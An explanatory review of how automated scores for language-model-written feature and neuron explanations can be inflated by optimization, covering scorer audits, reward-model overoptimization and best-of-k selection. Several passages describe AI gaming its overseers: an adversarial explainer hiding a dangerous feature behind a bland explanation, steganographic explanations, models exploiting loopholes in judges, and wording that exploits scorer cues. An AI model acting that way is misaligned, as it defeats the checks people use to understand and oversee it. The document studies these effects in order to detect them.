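# Goodhart effects when feature explanations are optimized against automated scorers

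## How feature explanations are scored, and what it means to optimize them

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers at each layer, and almost none of those numbers are labeled. Interpretability research tries to work out what they stand for. In much of this work, a language model now writes a short description of what an internal quantity responds to, and an automated procedure grades the description. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and OpenAI released GPT-4's descriptions and grades for all 307,200 neurons of a smaller model, GPT-2. That is too many to check by hand, so people rely on the grades to decide which descriptions to trust.

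Researchers also optimize for the grade. They pick the description with the best grade, rewrite descriptions until the grade goes up, and train models to write descriptions that get high grades. The grade can then improve faster than the descriptions do, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

A description of a feature is usually called an explanation. The explainer is the model or person that writes it, and a scorer is any automated procedure that gives it a number.

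### From activating texts to a score

A feature is a quantity inside a network that takes a value, its activation, on each token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A single neuron counts as a feature, but neurons are awkward things to describe, because most of them respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get around this. An SAE is a small extra network that takes the model's internal activation vector $x$ at one token, rewrites it as a much longer vector $f$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from $f$:

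$$f = \sigma(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The $W$s and $b$s are learned weights and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. In the version that *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes, training minimizes $\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|f\|_1$, which penalizes poor reconstruction and many active entries in $f$. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and researchers hope it has one meaning.

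In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) ran a model over 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each SAE feature was active. For each feature, they then showed Llama 3.1 70B, the explainer, 40 excerpts of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a concise description of the pattern.

A language model explained one feature twice, using different samples of excerpts. Given only the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly, it wrote that the feature represented the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, it wrote a much odder explanation: words for separation in space or time (buffers, zones, cushions), or colloquialisms such as "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television vampire slayer.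 A scorer, also a language model, then read each explanation alongside a mix of texts and predicted which texts activate the feature. The first explanation scored 0.74 and the second scored 0.93. The second also seems more accurate, since "Buffy" has little to do with protecting one thing from another.

### The main scores

Simulation is the score that Bills and colleagues used. A language model, the simulator, reads the explanation and predicts the feature's activation on every token of some texts. The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_i$, taken over all tokens together:

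$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_i-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat{a}_i-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}.$$

A perfect simulator scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0. Doubling every prediction doesn't change the score, so only the pattern of highs and lows matters. Because features are rarely active, random text would contain few examples, so researchers usually score on a mix of random texts and the texts that activate the feature most strongly.

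Detection and fuzzing, which Paulo and colleagues added as cheaper alternatives, ask for yes-or-no verdicts. In detection, the scorer judges whether a whole text matches the explanation. In fuzzing, some tokens carry marks and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens match it. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, writes both scores as balanced accuracy:

$$\mathrm{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[\text{yes} \mid \text{active}] + \Pr[\text{no} \mid \text{inactive}]\right).$$

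A scorer that answers yes to everything gets 0.5. Paulo and colleagues' main comparisons use 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts, so a score of 0.93 means 14 wrong verdicts and 0.74 means 52. Some papers use the same score names for a ranking measure, the area under the ROC curve, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. The choice of texts and marks alone can also reveal the correct answer, which is one reason to check a scorer before optimizing against it.

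Generation scores work in the opposite direction. A language model reads the explanation and writes new texts that ought to activate the feature, and the researchers run those texts through the network to see whether they do. He and colleagues use two versions. During training, an explanation $e$ gets the highest activation that any of its texts $T_e$ produces,

$$s(e) = \max_{t \in T_e} a_t,$$

and for evaluation they report the fraction of ten new sentences that reach more than half of the feature's highest recorded activation.

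One case from He and colleagues is feature 1943 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Its explanation on Neuronpedia, a public database of features, was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written to fit that explanation, about wrapping a button in an HTML template, produced an activation of 0. Their explainer's output was that the feature responds to the Dart programming language and several of its libraries and terms. A text written to fit that produced an activation of 135.54, well above the maximum of 80.589 recorded on Neuronpedia. This is strong evidence that the feature is related to Dart, but much weaker evidence that it responds only to Dart, because the test texts cover only what the explanation mentions.

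### What people want from an explanation

People want a description that is true of the feature on all the text they care about, precise enough to exclude text that doesn't activate the feature, and understandable to a person. A high correlation is not a goal in itself.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues set a strict standard in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), under which a neuron should activate on "all and only" the texts that its explanation picks out. Two measures test this. Recall is the share of activating texts that fit the explanation, and precision is the share of texts fitting the explanation that activate the feature. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give the example of a neuron that activates on pets, tested on six pictures showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The explanation "animal" has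 perfect recall but a precision of 0.5. "Dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67, and only "pet" scores 1 on both.

Explanations of language features can also be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the detection and fuzzing scores, describes a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" is too broad for this feature, and "stop after don't" is too narrow.

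Scores can miss such errors completely. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" always follows "Hello" in the dataset, the explainer will probably write "the word Tom", and the explanation will get a perfect score. The gap between score and accuracy can be large in practice too. Huang and colleagues tested the explanations of the 0.6% of GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had graded as best explained, and measured a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50.

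An explanation could help a simulator predict activations while being meaningless to a person, a worry that Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe as steganography, meaning a hidden message. Bills and colleagues checked for this and found that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Paulo and colleagues had people rate 81 explanations and found rank correlations with the human ratings of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. So the scores track what people value, but loosely enough that a search has plenty of room to raise them without making explanations better for people.

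### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" once someone uses it to control the outcome. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and Marilyn Strathern. For feature explanations, a Goodhart effect is a rise in the optimized score without a matching rise in the quality it was meant to measure. This can happen even when the explanation improves. If the score rises by 0.10 and the explanation improves by only 0.06 on the same scale, the other 0.04 is a Goodhart effect.

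Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Regressional.** Selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. Among twenty equally good explanations, the one with the top score is the one that happened to meet the easiest test texts.
- **Extremal.** Optimization pushes into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Adding detail to a one-line explanation tends to make it more accurate, but a search that keeps adding detail ends with a page-long list that fits the test texts and little else.
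- **Causal.** Someone changes a thing that went along with quality without being its cause. Explanations that name a specific word may be good because the explainer had spotted a clear pattern, and ordering it to name a word every time produces the word without the pattern.
- **Adversarial.** An agent with goals of its own exploits the measure. An explainer model that wanted to hide a dangerous feature could write a bland explanation that still lets the scorer answer correctly.

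Manheim and Garrabrant point out that the regressional mechanism is unavoidable with any inexact measure, even if nobody makes a mistake. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm from optimizing such a measure depends on how often the measure is very wrong. They call the law weak when further optimization doesn't help the true goal and strong when it does damage. Large errors favour the strong kind unless they are rare enough.

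### The overoptimization curve

The best-known measurements of this come from reward models, networks that learn to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more preference judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its judgments as the truth, the "gold" reward. They trained smaller proxy models on those judgments, optimized a language model's answers against a proxy, and tracked both rewards.

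The proxy reward kept climbing. The gold reward climbed with it for a while, flattened out, and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another) between the optimized model and the original. When they sampled $n$ answers and kept the one with the highest proxy reward, the gold reward followed

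$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, the formula was $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and proxies trained on more data also held up better.

Regressional error alone cannot produce this shape. If the proxy equals the truth $G$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero, then the expected truth at a proxy value $m$ is

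$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid m] = m \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

That is less than $m$, but it never decreases as $m$ grows. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the extremal mechanism, in which answers become unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later showed the same kind of curve for methods that train directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. He and colleagues train their explainer with one of these methods. However, the constants apply to chatbot answers and reward models, so they can't be used to determine where the peak lies for feature explanations or whether a given search comes near it.

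### Selection, revision and training

Explanations can be optimized against a scorer in three main ways. The mildest is selection, or best-of-$k$, which samples $k$ explanations, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The explainer receives no feedback from the scores, so the selected explanation is always one it could have produced without the scorer.

Explanations can also be revised using test results. OpenAI raised scores by asking GPT-4 for possible counterexamples to an explanation, measuring the neuron's activations on them, and having GPT-4 revise the explanation accordingly. In more recent systems, an agent runs the whole loop. The system in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) has separate tools for generating, refining and ranking hypotheses about a feature. Each round can start from the previous round's highest-scoring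 explanation, so many rounds can lead to explanations that the explainer would almost never produce in one attempt.

Training changes the explainer's weights. He and colleagues sample six explanations per feature, score each one using four generated texts, and pair the highest-scoring explanation with a lower-scoring one. They then train the explainer to make the higher-scoring explanation more likely, and repeat the procedure once with the updated explainer. Because the pairs come from thousands of features, phrasing that tends to raise scores across many features can become the explainer's default, even for features that haven't been scored.

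This order of strength is only a rule of thumb. Picking the best of 60,000 candidates applies much more optimization pressure than revising once in response to a real counterexample.

### Three parts of a score

Suppose a scorer $J$ grades an explanation $e$ on a set of contexts $C$. It helps to write the result as a sum:

$$S(e, C, J) = Q(e) + L(e, C) + B(e, J).$$

$Q$ is the explanation's true quality, on the score's own scale. $L$ is the luck of the contexts, meaning how much easier or harder these texts were for this explanation than the relevant texts are on average. $B$ is the scorer's quirk, meaning whatever this scorer adds or subtracts for reasons unrelated to quality, whichever texts are used. Later sections use this split in their calculations, but it is a simplification because real scores have a ceiling and the three parts can interact.

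A feature's score can depend heavily on which activating examples happen to be drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) redrew these examples at random and kept the rest of the pipeline fixed. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the draw accounted for 59% of the measured variance. The ten best-scoring features on one draw had no reliable overlap with the ten best on another. Optimizing against this sampling noise is ordinary overfitting, which Gao and colleagues describe as a special case of Goodhart's law.

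Scorers' quirks show up when they disagree about the same explanation. Paulo and colleagues report a feature whose explanation began "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters". The explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. Fuzzing only required the scorer to tell marked links from other marked text, whereas the simulator had to work out which part of the link activates the feature. A search that used fuzzing alone could barely have raised the explanation's score.

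The inflated score is harder to correct for the "Tom" after "Hello" feature. Its explanation is wrong on texts that the dataset does not contain, so drawing new texts from the same dataset does not lower the score. New texts help only if they cover what the old ones missed.

An increase in the score splits in the same way, $\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta L + \Delta B$, and often much of it is $\Delta Q$. The explanation that included "Buffy" scored higher than the tidy one because it described the feature better, and the Dart explanation beat the one about web development for the same reason. It would be a mistake either to dismiss every gain as an artefact or to take every gain at face value. Rescoring the same explanations on new texts, and then with a different scorer, shows how much of the increase remains.

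## Checking what a scorer rewards before optimizing against it

Once a search starts, anything that raises the score can end up in the explanations, so it helps to find out beforehand what raises it. A simple audit has three steps. The first is to give the scorer explanations that belong to other features and check whether the score drops sharply. The second is to score the same texts with crude rules that don't use the explanations and check how well those rules do. The third is to change good explanations in ways that should or shouldn't matter and check whether the score changes accordingly.

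### Shuffled explanations

A shuffled control pairs each feature with another feature's explanation and keeps everything else the same. Nearly all of these explanations are wrong, so scores should fall to chance. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* includes an early version, using 300 of GPT-4's explanations. Their mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56 on the neurons they described and 0.00 on random neurons. The gap narrowed when a trained classifier made its predictions from a group of neurons. Random groups scored as high as 0.69, compared with 0.73 for groups chosen to match the explanation. A classifier given enough neurons can detect a concept from almost any group of them, so a high score in this test was weak evidence for the explanation.

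Paulo and colleagues found a median score of 0.51 for random explanations on both fuzzing and detection, compared with about 0.75 for real ones. A quarter of the random explanations scored 0.57 or more on fuzzing by chance. *CoSy* (2024), a generation score for vision neurons, passed the same kind of check on 50 neurons with known labels.

Some scorers fail to separate good explanations from bad ones. Chen tried two small open models as simulators on 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. The models' predictions had average correlations of 0.012 and 0.000 with the true activations, and shuffled explanations did about as well. Using either model to pick the best of several explanations would amount to picking at random.

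This test is easy to pass, though, because a scorer can easily tell an explanation about cooking from one about Python. A search mostly compares explanations that are all on roughly the right topic. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier findings that many explanations can't distinguish a feature from very similar ones. Swapping explanations between similar features is therefore a more relevant test than swapping them at random.

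### Rules that ignore the explanation

Chen asked how high a score can get without any explanation. The main data were 1,001 fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of an SAE on GPT-2 small. Each run typically used 20 active texts and 5 inactive ones.

In fuzzing, a program marks every token in an active text whose activation is at least 0.3 times the text's maximum. An inactive text has no activations, so the program marks $n$ random tokens, where $n$ is the average number of active tokens in the active texts, rounded up. This makes $n too large, because the average includes weakly active tokens that fall below the threshold for marking. Inactive texts end up with 3.6 marks on average and active texts with 1.9.

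A rule that labels a text "no" if it has exactly $n$ marks, and "yes" otherwise, reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that scored the same runs were given the explanations and reached 0.838. The comparison is slightly unfair because Chen gave the rule $n$, which a scorer wouldn't have. A second rule, which doesn't need $n$, labels a text "yes" if it has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. Chen fixed this rule before looking at 500 new features, on which it reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the scorers. Results on 27 runs from a Gemma model were inconclusive about whether the second rule beat the scorers.

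Simulation scores on Neuronpedia's stored texts have a similar problem. The texts are 17 tokens long and cut so that the strongest activation falls in the middle, which it does in 91.3% of the active ones. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the true activations. If only middle tokens are ever active, Chen shows that the correlation is

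$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}},$$

where $\pi$ is the fraction of tokens that are middle tokens and $\kappa$ is the standard deviation of the middle activations divided by their mean. Take a feature that is equally active in the middle of 20 texts and silent in five others. Then $\pi = 1/17$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, so the rule scores 0.89 whatever the explanation says.

Cutting the texts differently removes this cue. For 49 features, Chen cut 64-token windows from web pages at random positions, and the middle-token rule's score fell to 0.003. On these natural windows, Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options, scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The real explanation scored higher for 46 of the 49 features. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. Jev had scored higher on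 the stored texts, at 0.478, but the middle-token rule scores well above that there without any explanation, so Jev's lower score on the natural windows is better evidence.

Chen therefore suggests counting a score as evidence about an explanation $e$ only if it beats the best explanation-free rule $g$ on the same texts and a shuffled explanation $\tilde{e}$ doesn't:

$$S(e) > \max_g S(g) \quad \text{and} \quad S(\tilde{e}) \le \max_g S(g).$$

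The stored fuzzing scores fail this test on average.

None of this proves that the language models used the cues. Chen gave each inactive text the marks of an active one, which lowered the counting rule's score to 0.499, and then had Llama 3.1 70B score the features again. Llama's score changed by only 0.001. The evidence on Gemini 2.0 Flash is less reassuring, because the model accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token was unmarked. Those texts may also have been harder to judge, but Llama's acceptance rate on the same texts dropped by only about 4 points.

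Chen also did not show that the cues change which features rank highest. Jev's scores on the stored texts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with its scores on natural windows, and only 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. These correlations are only weakly reassuring, because when Chen planted an artificial middle-token cue, it raised scores but barely changed the ranking. Nobody knows, then, whether the test would detect a real reordering.

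### Which cues an optimizer can use

Searching for the best explanation of a feature requires ranking that feature's explanations, which a ranking of features doesn't provide. Chen also compared explanations within features, using 105 explanations of the 49 features. For 36 features, the explanation that scored best on the stored texts also scored best on natural windows. The two disagreed for the other 13, but two halves of the same set of texts disagreed about as often, so ten windows per feature were too few to tell whether the difference between stored texts and natural windows mattered.

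There is still a reason to expect some cues to matter much more than others. Recall the split of a score into true quality $Q$, luck of the contexts $L$ and scorer's quirk $B$. When a search compares two explanations on the same texts, the difference in their scores includes

$$B(e_1, J) - B(e_2, J).$$

If a cue helps every explanation equally, this difference is zero. The cue inflates all the scores, but rewording an explanation can't use it to raise the score further. An optimizer can exploit a cue when an explanation's wording can make the scorer rely on it more. This is an argument rather than a measured result, because Chen didn't optimize any explanations.

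The number of marks in a text could affect scores in two ways. A scorer that uses the count regardless of the explanation inflates every score by the same amount. But an explanation can also make the count informative. If it ends with "usually a single word stands out", a text with one mark seems to fit and a text with four doesn't, so the scorer can answer correctly without any information about the feature. Paulo and colleagues instruct the explainer not to mention the marker symbols, which rules out the most blatant wording but would still allow the hint about a single word.

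Vague explanations might also score well. If a scorer relies on the marks only when the explanation doesn't help, the marks raise the scores of vague explanations more than those of precise ones, so the search selects less strongly against vagueness.

Even a constant cue shrinks the score differences between explanations. If the marks determine half of the verdicts correctly and the explanation determines the rest, two explanations that should differ by 0.10 will differ by only 0.05, which is harder to distinguish from noise.

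Simulation on a mix of top-activating and random texts offers a more natural target. A simulator can earn credit by predicting which texts are active, or by predicting which tokens within a text are active. Chen separates the two:

$$r = \eta\hat\eta\, r_b + \sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\; r_w.$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation within texts and $r_b$ the correlation between the texts' averages. $\eta^2$ is the share of variance in true activations that lies between texts, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions. Someone who knew only each text's average activation would score $\eta$. On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, that score averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160. So an explanation can gain a good deal by naming the subject of the top texts without locating the token that matters. Chen doesn't consider this credit a defect, because knowing the subject is real knowledge.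 But wording clearly affects this credit, so anyone optimizing the total should track $r_w$ separately.

One can test whether a cue is exploitable by adding wording that points to it to an explanation, then scoring the explanation on the original texts and on texts without the cue. A gain that appears only on the original texts comes from the cue. Training a scorer on texts with cues is also risky. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's stored texts, and it scored 0.526 on new features. The same model trained without explanations scored 0.438.

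### Changing explanations in known ways

Paraphrasing an explanation shouldn't change its score much. Van der Ben and colleagues tested three paraphrases per explanation and measured the share of variance in scores that came from stable differences between features rather than from wording or noise. On the two models tested, the share was 0.86 and 0.93 for simulation, 0.82 and 0.93 for detection, but only 0.24 and 0.27 for fuzzing. A search that only reworded explanations could therefore probably raise fuzzing scores.

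Making an explanation too narrow or too broad should lower its score. Oikarinen and colleagues use two tests to check whether a scoring formula does this, without involving the language model. Both start from correct labels for which inputs contain a concept. The missing labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, as if the explanation were too narrow. The extra labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if it were too broad. A formula passes if it lowers the score by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in both tests.

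Only five of the 18 formulas passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The table shows how much some of the scores changed in simulations of a neuron that is active on one input in a thousand and matches its concept perfectly.

| Score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Half the labels removed | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
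| Recall | −0.50 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | −0.25 | −0.0005 |
| Area under the ROC curve | −0.25 | −0.0008 |
| Pearson correlation, top-activating and random inputs | −0.39 | −0.0002 |
| Precision | 0 | −0.50 |
| Difference in mean activation | −0.0003 | −0.33 |
| Pearson correlation, all inputs | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| F1 | −0.33 | −0.33 |

The top four rows are an invitation to write broad explanations. For balanced accuracy the loss has a simple form. If the neuron is active on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the labels costs

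$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)},$$

because the extra labels fall on inactive inputs, which vastly outnumber active ones. By the same reasoning, an explanation that covers a hundred times as many inputs as it should loses only about 0.05 when $\gamma$ is 0.001. Missing half of the active inputs costs 0.25. A search that isn't sure what a feature responds to will do better by adding possibilities than by leaving any out. These figures assume random inactive texts, and hard negatives would make breadth more expensive.

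Pearson correlation passes the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues, but not when it is computed on the mix of top-activating and random texts that Bills and colleagues used to save money. Oikarinen and colleagues also took neurons whose correct explanations were known and measured how reliably each formula ranked those explanations above incorrect ones. Pearson correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, but it scored only 0.66 with the mixed sampling.

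Precision and the difference in mean activation have the opposite weakness, because they barely penalize an explanation for being too narrow. Generation scores usually use one of these measures, since they test only what the explanation mentions. Optimizing against such a score could produce an explanation that names one word that reliably activates the feature and omits everything else that does. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated texts and recall on existing ones, then combining them into an F1 score.

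Plain accuracy fails both tests. If a feature is active on one input in a thousand, an explanation that matches nothing is correct on 99.9% of inputs.

Adding random extra labels is a somewhat artificial way to make an explanation broader. When Oikarinen and colleagues instead used real broader categories from a dictionary of concepts, balanced accuracy detected the change for 65% of neurons in one vision model, up from none. It still failed the test, but by a smaller margin. A formula that passes can still be used with a language model that misjudges the texts, and these tests can't detect that because they use correct labels throughout.

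### Which weakness a search finds first

An audit may turn up several weaknesses, and the worst one isn't necessarily the one that a search will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this for models trained on maths problems with a language model as the judge. Such judges sometimes accept worthless answers, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". The score they propose, exposure, multiplies how often the model produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it:

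$$\text{exposure} = \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}.$$

Before training, the researchers measured each pattern's frequency $\hat{p}$ and the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) on it. The model came to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main training runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. FPR alone identified this pattern in six of the 12 runs, and $\hat{p}$ alone did so in two. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues chose two patterns that exposure and one of its factors ranked differently, and exposure gave the correct prediction every time.

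A model can't earn a reward for a pattern it never produces, even if the judge would reward that pattern. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why a model was slow to exploit a bias towards a certain format. The model could produce that format only 66% of the time, whereas it had little trouble with flattering tone or self-praise.

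The evidence that exposure predicts exploits comes from one small model and 14 known patterns. The patterns occurred so rarely on their own that Lyu and colleagues first had to add them to the model's training examples. Exposure also predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to another pattern that the judge accepted more often.

The same calculation can be done for explanations, although nobody has tested it there. Most scorers for explanations give grades instead of a yes or no, so one has to choose a threshold, say 0.8, and count how often a bad explanation gets above it. Here is an example with invented numbers:

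| Pattern in the explanation | How often the explainer writes it | How often it wrongly scores above 0.8 | Exposure per 1,000 explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad topic instead of the specific word | 12% | 15% | 18 |
| Long list of alternatives | 3% | 40% | 12 |
| Hint about the number of marks | 0.02% | 90% | 0.18 |

The hint about marks is the most likely to fool the scorer when an explanation includes it, but with these numbers it's the least urgent problem. If a search samples six explanations for each of 1,000 features, we would expect about 108 undeserved high scores from broad topics, 72 from lists, and one from hints.

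The order of the top two is less certain. A pattern gains ground in training only if it does better than the explainer's average output. Lyu and colleagues therefore also try a version that replaces the false-positive rate with its lead over the average acceptance rate $q_0$:

$$\frac{\hat{p}\,(\text{FPR} - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}.$$

If 10% of all explanations score above 0.8, broad-topic explanations exceed that rate by 5 percentage points and lists exceed it by 30. Multiplying each difference by how often that type of explanation occurs gives 0.006 for broad topics and 0.009 for lists, so lists now rank first.

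Estimating the false-positive rate requires explanations known to be bad, which the earlier checks supply. Adding a hint about marks to shuffled explanations shows how often the hint alone earns a high score. For broad topics, one can deliberately broaden good explanations.

The frequencies depend on the explainer and its instructions, so they need to be measured again whenever either changes. If an agent that revises explanations can read the scorer's prompt and starts hinting at marks in 5% of its attempts, the exposure of that pattern rises from 0.18 to 45 per 1,000, making it the biggest problem of the three. Telling the agent not to mention marks lowers the frequency again but doesn't make the scorer any harder to fool.

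## Picking the best of many candidate explanations

The simplest way to optimize an explanation is to generate many candidates and keep the highest-scoring one. The research lab Transluce used this method to describe all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model made by Meta. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains the method and reports how well the winning scores held up on new texts and under a different scorer, a test few others have done for feature explanations.

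### How best-of-k works

Choi and colleagues collected a million chatbot conversations and 10 billion tokens of web text, and split them into training, validation and test parts. For each neuron, they found the training texts that activate it most strongly. The explainer, GPT-4o-mini, received 10 to 20 of these texts with the most active tokens marked, and wrote a description. They repeated this step up to 50 times per neuron, changing the texts and the worked example in the prompt to get different descriptions.

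The variety matters because the best of 50 near-identical descriptions is hardly better than the first. Adding more worked examples to the prompt lowered the scores, as did asking the model to reason step by step. Choi and colleagues suspect that both changes made the descriptions less varied. But reduced variety can't fully explain the effect of extra examples, since they lowered the score even when the explainer wrote only one description. The best prompt may also depend on the features. *Circuit Insights* (2025) notes that a later, broader study of prompts on SAE features sometimes contradicts these findings.

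Choi and colleagues then scored each neuron's candidate descriptions on the 20 validation texts that activate the neuron most strongly, plus five random texts included to penalize broad descriptions. They kept the description with the highest simulation score.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as the simulator because a large one would have been too slow for so many predictions. They had no accurate descriptions to train it on, since producing those was the goal of the project. So they first trained a preliminary simulator on activations paired with randomly chosen descriptions of about 2,100 neurons, some good and some bad. They then used it to pick the best description for each of 2,000 other neurons, and trained the final simulator on those descriptions. This is a sensible way to start without accurate descriptions, but any bias in the preliminary simulator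 could carry over to the final one.

The winner's average score rose with $k$ along a power law, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A curve fitted to the results for up to 25 candidates correctly predicted the averages for 26 to 50.

Choi and colleagues then distilled the best descriptions by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini to produce such descriptions directly. They trained it on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. On other neurons, 50 samples from the distilled model scored as high as an estimated 150 from the original. For the published database, they sampled 25 descriptions from the distilled model for each neuron and kept the best. They did this twice per neuron because these neurons can be strongly positive or strongly negative. The database cost about $21,000, or roughly a tenth of a cent per candidate.

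Luck with particular validation texts can't explain the distilled model's higher scores, because such luck doesn't carry over to other neurons. The scores could still reflect a habit of writing in a way that suits the simulator, since the model would apply that habit to every neuron.

Other researchers have since used these descriptions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses them to interpret the neurons involved when Llama names a state's capital. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) uses them to classify neural activity on moral prompts, without verifying individual descriptions on those prompts. If selection inflates the scores, people who rely on those scores will overestimate how accurate the descriptions are.

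### How well the winners held up

To check for overfitting, Choi and colleagues rescored the winning descriptions of 100 random neurons on the test texts. The new scores were often slightly lower, and the two sets differed by 0.04 on average. They conclude that overfitting isn't a major problem at $k=25$, although it may raise their absolute scores a little.

That seems fair as far as luck with the texts goes. They don't say whether 0.04 is the average drop or the average absolute difference. If it's the absolute difference, the average drop is smaller still. They also point out that the two sets of scores were highly correlated, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because some neurons are much easier to describe than others, and their descriptions would score well both times even if the choice among candidates were mostly luck.

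The test texts also came from the same sources as the validation texts, and most were again the strongest activating examples. A description that is wrong about weaker activations would do equally well on both sets. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions don't represent a neuron's full behaviour. Users of their interface found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

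Choi and colleagues also compared the machine descriptions with human ones. Four experts tried describing some neurons, and the one who consistently scored higher, an author of the paper, went on to describe 100. This annotator saw the same training texts as the explainer and wrote about three descriptions per neuron, and could see the simulator's score on the validation texts and revise the description to raise it. On the test texts, the best machine descriptions averaged 0.61 and the best human ones 0.55. The machine's description scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

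For one neuron, the machine wrote "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" and gave three examples, and its explanation scored 0.83. The human also wrote that the neuron responds to reinforcement learning terms, but gave different examples, such as policy, training and efficiency, and that explanation scored 0.74. Most readers would probably learn the same thing from both.

The fine-tuned simulator was trained on descriptions from a similar explainer, so it might have favoured the machine-written descriptions. Choi and colleagues therefore scored both sets again with a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which they prompted to simulate without fine-tuning. The machine-written descriptions still scored higher overall, 0.38 to 0.34, and scored higher on 65 of the 100 neurons.

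These results don't settle whether any of the machine's lead was specific to the fine-tuned simulator. The lead shrank from 0.06 under that simulator to 0.04 under the prompted one. But both sides' scores also fell by about 38%, so the lead stayed at about the same share of the human score (11% and then 12%). The smaller lead could therefore mean only that the prompted simulator gives lower scores to everything. The fall from 75 wins to 65 is slightly stronger evidence of a scorer-specific gain, though a noisier scorer would also produce more upsets.

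The comparison between human and machine is a poor guide to how much selection inflates scores. Both chose their descriptions with the help of the fine-tuned simulator, so part of any inflation cancels out. The machine's 25 attempts, against the human's three, probably inflated its scores more, but only the human could learn from each score.

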